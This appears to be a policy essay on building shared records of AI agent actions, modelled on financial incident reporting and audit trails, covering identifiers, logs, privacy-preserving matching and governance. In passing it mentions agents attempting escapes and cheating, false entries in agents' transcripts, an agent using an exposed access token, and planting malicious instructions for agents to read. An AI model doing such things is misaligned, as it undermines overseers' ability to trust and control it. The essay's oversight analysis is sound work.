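When a regulator knows which firms must report incidents, it can calculate the number of reported incidents per firm. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. According to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026), firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. Public AI incident databases can't provide even this crude rate. DORA also counts "a series of linked events" as an incident, which avoids some of the problems with California's term "single incident".

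The total still isn't a count of separate failures, because one event can lead to many reports. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* names two events that did, an outage of the TARGET payment services in February and the power cut in Spain and Portugal in April. About 29% of the incidents began with a failure at a third party. According to the *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026) from CNMV, Spain's securities regulator, reporting practices still differ between countries and sectors, so a country with more reports may only have firms that report more diligently.

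### Where an AI deployment differs from a trade

A share trade has a price, a quantity, a buyer and a seller, and a share in a given company is the same at every broker. An AI agent's action could be anything from drafting a letter to deleting a database, and two firms that use the same model may run different versions with different instructions. Gupta and colleagues can define an incident by a 5% price move because every trade has a price, but no such number exists for bad medical advice. These differences make a single database of everything that AI systems do unworkable.

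Particular kinds of AI action can be reported even though AI activity as a whole isn't standardized. A payment has an amount, a payer and a payee whether or not an agent made it, and the deletion of a storage volume isn't much harder to describe. Privately negotiated swaps weren't standardized either, and regulators eventually made the reports usable by agreeing on formats and identifiers. The number of records alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) already takes in more than 100 trillion a year.

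Licensing is a more serious difference. Financial regulators know which brokers and exchanges have to report, and they can shut down a firm that refuses. PocketOS needed no licence to use a coding agent, and no authority has a list of the companies that use them. ssavitt concedes that brokers built their records under threat of losing their licences and that AI companies face no comparable pressure. This weakens the comparison considerably, because a regulator can't tell which companies have failed to report if it doesn't know which ones should.

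Lawmakers could avoid part of the problem by copying the CAT, which requires reports from investors' brokers rather than from investors. Large developers and cloud hosts are few enough to find, and they could report on behalf of thousands of small customers. But they would report only what reaches them, which often leaves out what the customer's software did next.

A trade also leaves a record on both sides, which makes omissions easier to find. Suppose each side independently fails to report 2% of trades. If only one side has to report, the regulator misses 2% of trades and has no sign that they are missing. If both have to report, it misses only the trades that neither side reports, which is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. When only one side reports a trade, the regulator sees an unmatched report.

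Many of an agent's actions also leave two records. The agent's operator and the bank both have entries for the forged invoice, so the difference here mainly changes what to report. The actions worth collecting are those that pass from one organisation to another, because the other organisation can confirm them. Conversations are less suitable, since nobody would expect ordinary users to file reports on their chats. Internal use may involve no second party until an agent reaches another organisation's servers, as at Hugging Face. Even two matching records can fail to reveal the harm, because the bank's and the operator's entries would both show only that the money went to the account on the invoice.

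Finance routinely collects trading records centrally, but privacy concerns rule out doing the same with AI prompts and outputs. Removing customers' names made the CAT much less sensitive, but a conversation without a name may still contain a diagnosis, a family dispute or a company's unreleased product, and the details may identify the person anyway. Privacy is a much weaker objection to reporting which model acted, when, and with what kind of tool, if the text stays with the company that has it. An investigator with good grounds could then ask for the text, if the company hasn't deleted it, much as US regulators ask brokers for the names behind CAT accounts.

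The comparison fails for open-weight models run on private machines, because there is no broker between the user and the model. A reporting duty on the banks and websites that these models contact as agents could still catch some of the effects, but only where those services can tell that an agent was acting.

Most of these differences shrink when the deployer is a bank. Banks already have a licence, a supervisor and long experience of filing reports, so they are the deployers for which financial methods are most likely to suit AI.

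### What financial supervisors know about their own sector

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026, including 130 central banks and other financial authorities. Of the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI to some degree. Only 24% of the authorities collected data on that adoption, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

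The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) seems to contradict this. The Board coordinates financial regulators from the world's larger economies, and a "large majority" of the members that answered its survey collected such data. But the survey had only 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. In the Cambridge survey, 24% of authorities collected such data, which is about 31 if all 130 answered the question, and 61% of the sample were in emerging or developing countries. The two results could both be right if the authorities that collect data are mostly in large economies.

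Even the authorities that collect data don't collect much. Fewer than half of the Board's respondents collected it every year, and none collected it more often. They mostly used surveys, many of them voluntary, and had no common definition of AI. For example, when banks modify models they bought, some may classify them as third-party models and others as their own. Respondents also found it hard to monitor AI suppliers, because financial regulators have no authority over many of them.

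The Board proposes that supervisors count how many firms use each widely used model, how many critical services depend on one supplier, and how many of the largest banks rely on outside AI for critical work. All three counts are exposure reports, and the Board found no direct way to measure whether different firms' models react to one another in the market.

Outages offer an indirect way to measure dependence on AI. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices were associated with ChatGPT outages. Outsiders can do such studies without private records because outages and share prices are public. The finding suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT to affect trading, but it doesn't show which investors use it or for what.

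*FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board has since turned to advice for firms, consulting in June 2026 on 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI. The Board calls them a menu and doesn't intend them as an international standard, so they won't produce comparable data by themselves.

### How much finance depends on a few models

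In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's, so at least 33% must have used both OpenAI's and Google's (76% + 57% − 100%). A firm with two suppliers may be able to switch when one fails, but only if the other's model does the same job well enough. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that supervisors examine this in depth.

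The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked British financial firms to name their main model suppliers. The top three suppliers accounted for 44% of all mentions in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. But firms rated only 12% of their uses of foundation models, which are large and general-purpose, as highly important to the business. By that measure, finance drew heavily on a few suppliers in 2024 but didn't yet depend on their models for much of its essential work. The figures are two years old, and AI agents have improved a lot since then.

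Supervisors use the same models as the banks. In the Cambridge survey, 48% of regulators used OpenAI's. If regulators adopted Kurshan and colleagues' proposal to monitor banks with AI agents, those agents might miss some of the same problems the banks miss.

Danielsson and Uthemann (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025) warn that firms using similar models from the same few vendors may all react to bad news in the same way within minutes. They want supervisors to track which models each division of a bank uses and where those models come from. They also doubt that existing supervision can control such systems. Fines and lost bonuses don't deter an algorithm, banks generally can't explain how their AI reaches decisions, and after a failure it may be impossible to tell whether the bank, the vendor or the model's developer was to blame.

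Regulators can't fine an AI system, but they couldn't fine a trading program in 2010 either. They fine the firm, which can switch the program off. Deciding who is to blame for harm is more difficult. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators would hold the financial firm primarily responsible, but only 18% of the firms and 16% of AI vendors agreed. According to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026), the Cambridge researchers think that holding the firm responsible becomes harder when a vendor supplies and manages a system that acts on its own. But this is a reason for more detailed records, since a supervisor can't divide the blame without knowing what each company did.

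### The EU's register of technology suppliers

DORA also has an exposure report. Every financial firm must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services from outside suppliers, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024). The EBA, the EU's banking authority, says firms submit the register once a year and whenever their supervisor asks. Firms must also tell the supervisor in good time about any planned contract that would support a critical function.

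Supervisors have already used the registers to identify suppliers that the financial system can't easily do without. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities collected the registers, then assessed how important each supplier was, whether it supported critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers could object before the final decision. The authorities can now examine how the designated companies manage their risks, even though those companies aren't banks.

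The list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* (2 December 2026), several officials said they expected one to be added, but none gave a date. Specialist AI companies may be missing because European firms weren't using their models for critical work when the authorities drew up the list. They may also be missing because firms buy their models through cloud providers. A bank that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, for example, has its contract with Microsoft.

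A register of contracts would also miss models that firms use without a formal contract. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms often use pre-trained models this way, as when a bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. The bank would be safe from an outage at the developer, but it would still share any flaw in the model with everyone else who had downloaded it.

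The authorities plan to analyse the registers together with the incident reports, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A hypothetical example shows why this could be useful. Suppose that 30 of a country's 1,000 banks report in one month that an agent paid a forged invoice, and that 27 of the 30 use Model A. The reports alone wouldn't show that Model A is worse than other models, because if most banks use it, most reports will come from its users anyway. But if the register shows that 600 of the 1,000 banks use Model A, supervisors can calculate that 4.5% of its users had an incident (27 of 600), six times the rate among the other banks (3 of 400, or 0.75%). If the model made no difference, the chance of 27 or more of the 30 reports coming from its users would be about 3 in 10,000. Supervisors would still have to check whether the banks using Model A gave their agents more invoices to pay.

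They could do none of this if the register named only the cloud provider. The authorities issued a statement on advanced AI on 31 July 2026, but Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* points out that it is addressed to financial firms and creates no new duties for AI companies. DORA does require financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers to cover incident notices, audits and cooperation with regulators. Firms could use the same contracts to make each supplier state which model and version it is providing.

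## What could a shared record of AI deployments contain?

Four possible designs for a shared record would reveal very different parts of the same incident. A register of suppliers shows which companies depend on a model, but not what the model did. Regulators could also pool incident reports in one database, require companies to keep logs and produce them on request, or collect a continuous central feed of records, as the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) does for trading.

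### Four designs and one fraud

In an invented example, a developer releases a new version of its model on 2 March 2026. A bookkeeping vendor's payment agent starts using it that day, and the new version happens to check unfamiliar suppliers less carefully. Over the next week a fraudster emails forged invoices to the vendor's customers, and the agent pays 40 of them, each sent to a different customer, into one account. All 40 customers use the same bank. By the end of the month only two have noticed. One complains to the vendor and the other to the bank.

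| Design | What a regulator could learn | When | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of deployments | The vendor's agent can make payments and uses the new version | Before the fraud | That anything went wrong |
| Pooled incident database | Two customers lost money to forged invoices | Late March | The other 38 payments |
| Logs produced on request | Why the agent trusted a particular invoice | After the regulator asks | Payments nobody asks about, and deleted logs |
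| Continuous central feed | 40 customers' agents paid the same new account | Within days | Whether the invoices were forged |

The register would be most useful late in the investigation, because once the developer confirms that the new version is at fault, investigators could look up which other products use it. The pooled database would contain two reports from two companies. If both named the model version, an analyst might connect them, but two reports about a popular model are very weak evidence.

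An investigator could learn why the agent made the mistake only from the developer's logs, but would have to know which payment to ask about and ask before the logs are deleted. A developer that deletes prompts after 30 days would have none left from 2 March by early April.

The feed would give the earliest warning, though a real supplier that had just won 40 new customers would look the same in it. The feed would also work for fraud spread over several vendors, none of which could see the total. A comment that the SEC quotes in its April 2026 release similarly points out that a broker can't tell when a large trader has passed a reporting threshold by trading through several firms, but regulators with the CAT could.

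Regulators could also combine these designs by collecting short records centrally and leaving the conversations with the companies, much as US regulators find an account in the CAT and then ask the broker for the customer's name. The SEC has asked whether brokers could answer such requests automatically. The combined design works only if AI companies still have their records, so they would need a duty to preserve them, as GovAI recommends.

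### The smallest useful record

If the record covers only actions that pass between organisations, seven fields would be enough to find the companies involved and match their logs. The table shows their values for one of the forged invoices.

| Field | Example | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Payment agent 4.2, Model M, release of 2 March | Find other deployments of the same version |
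| Operator | The vendor's legal entity identifier | Ask the right company for the full log |
| Agent identifier | A7, action 3 | Match the vendor's entry to the bank's |
| Time | 4 March 2026, 09:14:09 UTC, accurate to one second | Put events in order |
| Kind of action | Payment | Separate payments from harmless lookups |
| Service contacted | The bank's legal entity identifier | Find the other half of the record |
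| Outcome | Accepted | Separate completed actions from refused ones |

The version can't replace the agent identifier. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls a version tag a partial identifier because two agents from the same release can share it. The bank also has to store "A7, action 3" with the payment, or the investigator will again have to match entries by time.

If the agent uses a dedicated payment tool, the operator's software already has all seven fields, so none of them needs any conversation text. "Kind of action" is harder to fill in when an agent pays through an ordinary web browser, because a click on a bank's website looks much like any other click. The operator's software would have to read the page to classify the action. It could still report only the category, but it would sometimes choose the wrong one. "Outcome" records only the service's reply. "Accepted" doesn't mean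 that the payment was right, and if the invoice turned out to be forged, a later correction would have to record that.

These fields are too few to expose the fraud by themselves. A regulator could see that the agent had made thousands of payments that week, but not that 40 went to the same account. Payment records would also need the payee's account and the amount. A deletion record might need to identify the storage volume and show whether the deletion was reversible. Regulators should add such fields sparingly, because many of the thousand or so fields in early American swap reports were submitted blank.

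A record can reveal sensitive personal information even if it leaves out the text of messages. For example, if it shows that someone's personal agent contacts a cancer clinic's booking service every three weeks, a reader could guess that the person is being treated for cancer.

### Identifiers, logs and real-time monitoring

In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues describe three ways to make agents more visible, and the minimal record depends on two of them.

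An agent identifier is a marker on some of an agent's outputs, such as a header on a request it sends to a bank. Its designer has to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or shows only that some agent was involved. The identifier can also link to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's goals, permissions and safety test results.

An activity log records inputs and outputs at whatever level of detail the risk justifies. Chan and colleagues expect the deployer's log to better show how a tool affected the agent, and the tool provider's log to better show what the tool did. They also warn that some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running, so companies may have to keep logs long after that.

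Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and doesn't require anyone to store them, so it is compatible with contracts under which the developer keeps no data. A vendor could, for example, pause every payment to a new supplier until the customer approves it. But monitoring catches only problems that software can recognise immediately, and it leaves no evidence for later investigators. Chan and colleagues recommend further study of all three measures, not immediate adoption.

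*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) develops the first measure, which gives each instance of a system (roughly one chat session) an identifier and links any agents that the instance creates back to the original. In one example, someone's agent creates many sub-agents, perhaps through different companies, to make scam phone calls. The phone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the call, and the police follow the links to the original agent and its user. The paper concedes that the police might manage this anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the identifiers would mainly save time.

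An identifier for a session doesn't necessarily show who is responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats linking the identifier to a legally responsible person or company as a separate step, called identity binding, and compares it to a car's licence plate and registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when there is good reason, much as internet providers identify customers for criminal investigations.

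A shared record could also contain certificates, in which an auditor or another party vouches for an agent, for example by stating which tools it can use. Experience with privacy certificates for websites is discouraging. TRUSTe, a company that issued them, often skipped checks it claimed to make, and a 2009 study found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those without its certificate.

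Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published a more concrete plan after an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An agent would register with a third party under a responsible person or company and receive a pseudonymous identifier. A shop might accept any registered agent, while a bank asked to move a large sum could also check the agent's profile, which would list its model, its provider and what it may do. A neutral party would hold sensitive details and release them only through legal process after harm. The plan would also have to work for agents that people copy, split or merge, some of which might exist for only 20 milliseconds.

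The plan uses "pairwise" identifiers. In identity standards, this normally means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same agent, so companies can't combine their records to track the agent. This protects privacy, but two banks harmed by the same agent couldn't find that out by comparing identifiers. They would have to go through the registry, whose operator could track every agent.

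### What current standards cover

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed the technical standards available in April 2026 and found none that covered an agent from its creation to its actions on someone's behalf. They rated SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, as ready for use. It can prove which process sent a request but not whether the process had permission. OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to let one program act for a user, works when a user authorises one agent but not when that agent passes the task to another. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, deliberately leaves identity to other standards. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, also leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols.

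Companies often don't use the identifiers that exist. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If a vendor's agents all share one key, a bank can see that a payment came from the vendor but not which agent sent it. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that it was too early to say whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

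### Forged and missing identifiers

Suppose that the vendor's agent really is A7. *IDs for AI Systems* distinguishes three ways in which the bank could end up with a false identifier:

- Tampering: someone changes "A7" to "A9" between the vendor and the bank.
- ID spoofing: a fraudster invents an identifier and claims that the vendor issued it.
- Instance spoofing: a fraudster copies the genuine "A7" and attaches it to a different agent.

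Ordinary encrypted connections largely prevent tampering. A digital signature guards against invented identifiers, because only the vendor has the secret key needed to produce it. To stop copying, the vendor has to tie each signature to a specific request, so that a signature on one payment can't be reused for another. The paper notes that these defences have weaknesses.

Anyone who steals a signing key can sign anything. If the exposed access token that OpenAI's agent used on Hugging Face in May had carried a signed identifier, the signature would have been valid but would have identified the wrong party.

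Leaving the identifier out is easier than forging it. Someone can strip it from a request, choose a provider that doesn't issue identifiers, or run the agent privately. An agent that cheats someone can then return under another name. Reid and colleagues point out that privately run agents have no issuer comparable to a commercial platform, and that commercial platforms have no reason to issue identifiers to agents they don't control.

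*IDs for AI Systems* recommends giving agents without an identifier more limited access, for example fewer requests per minute, rather than refusing them all. A bank that did this would give operators a reason to identify their agents without shutting out those who can't. The limits work only if the bank can recognise an agent, and one that controls an ordinary browser may look like a human customer.

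### Comparing records without handing them over

Companies can answer some questions jointly while keeping their records private, most simply by sharing totals. Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers publish a "deployment card" after each financial quarter, with figures on misuse, attempted escapes and cheating by agents, and show the more sensitive figures only to auditors or regulators. Stein and colleagues suggest collecting data on AI usage in the way that Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies.

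Companies can also calculate a total without disclosing their own contributions. Suppose that three banks have counted 12, 7 and 21 agent payments to a suspicious account. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one bank adds to its count and the other subtracts:

- Bank A submits 12 + 500 − 900 = −388.
- Bank B submits 7 − 500 + 300 = −193.
- Bank C submits 21 − 300 + 900 = 621.

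The random numbers cancel out, so the submissions add up to 40, but no single submission reveals a bank's count. The total doesn't show which payments to investigate, and if one bank made a mistake, the total would be wrong and nobody could tell where the mistake was. Any two banks could also work out the third's count together by subtracting their own counts from the total.

Two companies need to match identifiers to find events they have in common. They could each scramble their identifiers with the same public formula, called a hash, and compare the results. This is weak protection if the identifiers are guessable. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can quickly hash them all to see which one matches.

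A better method is private set intersection. The bank turns each identifier into a number *h* and raises it to a secret power *a*. The vendor does the same with its identifiers and its own secret power *b*. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the other's numbers. An identifier on both lists produces the same final number, because

(*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ.

The arithmetic uses a number system in which neither company can feasibly reverse the other's exponentiation, so in the standard version each company learns only which of its identifiers are on both lists and how long the other list is. The method finds only exact matches, so if each company stores 99% of identifiers correctly and the errors are independent, it misses about 2% of the real matches. A dishonest company could fill its list with guesses to find out what is on the other list, so somebody has to limit the number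 of queries.

When the two sides have no identifier in common, an investigator can plant a signal for the agent to read, as Chocron and colleagues propose, and the developer can search its own logs and return only the matches. When the researchers searched for features of style and topic instead of an exact code, they found 96.4% of the marked conversations but also wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones. For web pages, the figures were 96.9% and 10.6%. If 1,000 other conversations were active at the time, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 15 false matches alongside the right one. The developer would have to check them all before suspending an account or giving anyone a name.

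None of these methods stops a company from rewriting its log before an investigator asks for it. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable. The company calculates a short fingerprint of each entry together with the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint *n* = hash(fingerprint *n* − 1, entry *n*).

Every day, the organization keeping the log sends its latest fingerprint to an outside body. If someone later changes an entry from March, that entry's fingerprint and all the following ones change too, and they no longer match the outside body's copies. The outside body never sees the log and needs to store only a few dozen characters a day.

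Lodging a log's fingerprint with a regulator reveals almost no detail about the log, but it proves only that the log hasn't changed since then. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the false entries in the OpenAI agents' transcripts along with the true ones. A company can also delete the log, leaving the regulator with nothing to check the fingerprint against, although the regulator would still know that a log had existed.

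### What a central feed might cost

The CAT's original 2025 budget came to about $1.60 per million events. At that rate, the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed from the July attack would have cost about three cents to process.

Developers' usage studies mostly report percentages, so the volume for the whole industry has to be assumed. If AI systems handle 10 billion requests a day and each request produces five records, that makes about 18 trillion records a year, which would cost about $29 million at the CAT's rate.

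This is only a rough guide. Much of the cost of such a system is probably fixed, so a smaller one would cost more per record. When the SEC planned a CAT closer to this size in 2016, it expected the system to cost about $3.80 per million records. At that rate, the AI feed would cost about $69 million. The CAT's records are also short and standardised. Conversations are much longer, and someone would have to remove personal details from them.

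The central budget also leaves out what companies spend on preparing their records. If 20,000 companies each spent $5,000 a year, the total would be $100 million, more than either estimate for the database. These costs are unlikely to rule out a feed of short records, but they are a good reason to start with a few kinds of action, such as payments and deletions.

### Who should hold the data

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) argues for shared monitoring because nobody has an overall view when agents from many organisations interact. Each candidate to run this monitoring has a different weakness.

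A government body can compel companies to report and can act on what it learns. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends a legally mandated system and compares advanced AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and sensitive biological research. But a government with a feed of agents' actions could use it to watch its citizens.

An industry body can work faster and understands the technology. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has an agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement in practice. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response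 for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the goal as getting useful information to the right people in time. An association of developers is well placed to warn its members about a new attack, but customers who lose money aren't members. The association would also be a poor judge of whether a member was at fault.

GovAI's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* predicts that private companies will build most of the technology anyway, because it makes their products more valuable. It says governments may have a role in making sure that the systems are secure, treat all agents fairly and work together.

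An independent investigator could demand logs after a serious incident, as transport safety boards do after a crash, so it wouldn't need a permanent database. Stein and colleagues credit those boards with sharply reducing deaths, though only in high-income countries. But an investigator can't examine an incident that nobody noticed or recover logs that the company has deleted.

Splitting the work seems best. A government body could hold the register, which is small and contains no individual actions. Companies could keep the logs for a required period and store fingerprints of them outside the company. An independent investigator could have the power to demand the logs. A continuous feed would be easiest to justify for actions such as payments, which banks already record.

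### Objections to a shared record

The most serious objection to a shared record is that it could be used for surveillance. Chan and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that if agents do much of what people now do for themselves, information about the agents may be almost the same as information about their users. They suggest limiting how many records anyone can see and in how much detail. A researcher might get only totals, and a regulator might need to show a compelling reason to identify one user. Access rules help, but a later government can change them and misuse data that has already been collected. For personal use of AI, this seems a good enough reason to reject a continuous feed. It applies less to a company's payment agent, because the bank already has a record of the payment.

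A central database would also attract thieves. A stolen register could show which companies still use a version with a known fault. Chan and colleagues (2025) add that leaked activity records could help attackers choose valuable targets and plant malicious instructions on websites that a particular agent often visits. Leaving the logs with the companies avoids a single large theft, but some small companies will protect their logs badly. Short retention periods would reduce the damage in either case, but would leave fewer records for investigations that start late.

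Companies will object that the records expose trade secrets. The operator and version fields alone would let a developer's rivals see who its customers are and how quickly they upgrade. This objection is a strong argument against publishing the records or letting an industry body hold identifiable ones, but a weak argument against giving a regulator confidential access.

The hardest objection to answer is that customers might move to channels that nobody records. If hosted models were subject to reporting duties and private copies weren't, a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to run a private copy. A reporting duty on the services that agents contact would reduce this incentive, because it would apply whichever model the agent used.

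Chan and colleagues warned of a danger in this approach in 2024. If banks and other essential services accepted only agents from certified companies, users would have to accept those companies' terms, including any excessive logging. To avoid this, they suggest that an organisation similar to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates, could issue identifiers to people who run their own agents. Hadfield and colleagues raise a related concern, that strict limits on agents' payments could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a transaction.

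None of the four designs would fully cover open-weight models. Cloud companies could ask customers who run very large numbers of agents to show that they keep logs, but a few companies dominate the cloud market, so this would let them observe much of society. Reports from the services that private agents contact would help, but if someone uses a model on a laptop to write a blackmail letter and sends it from an ordinary email account, the only record of the model's involvement is on the laptop.
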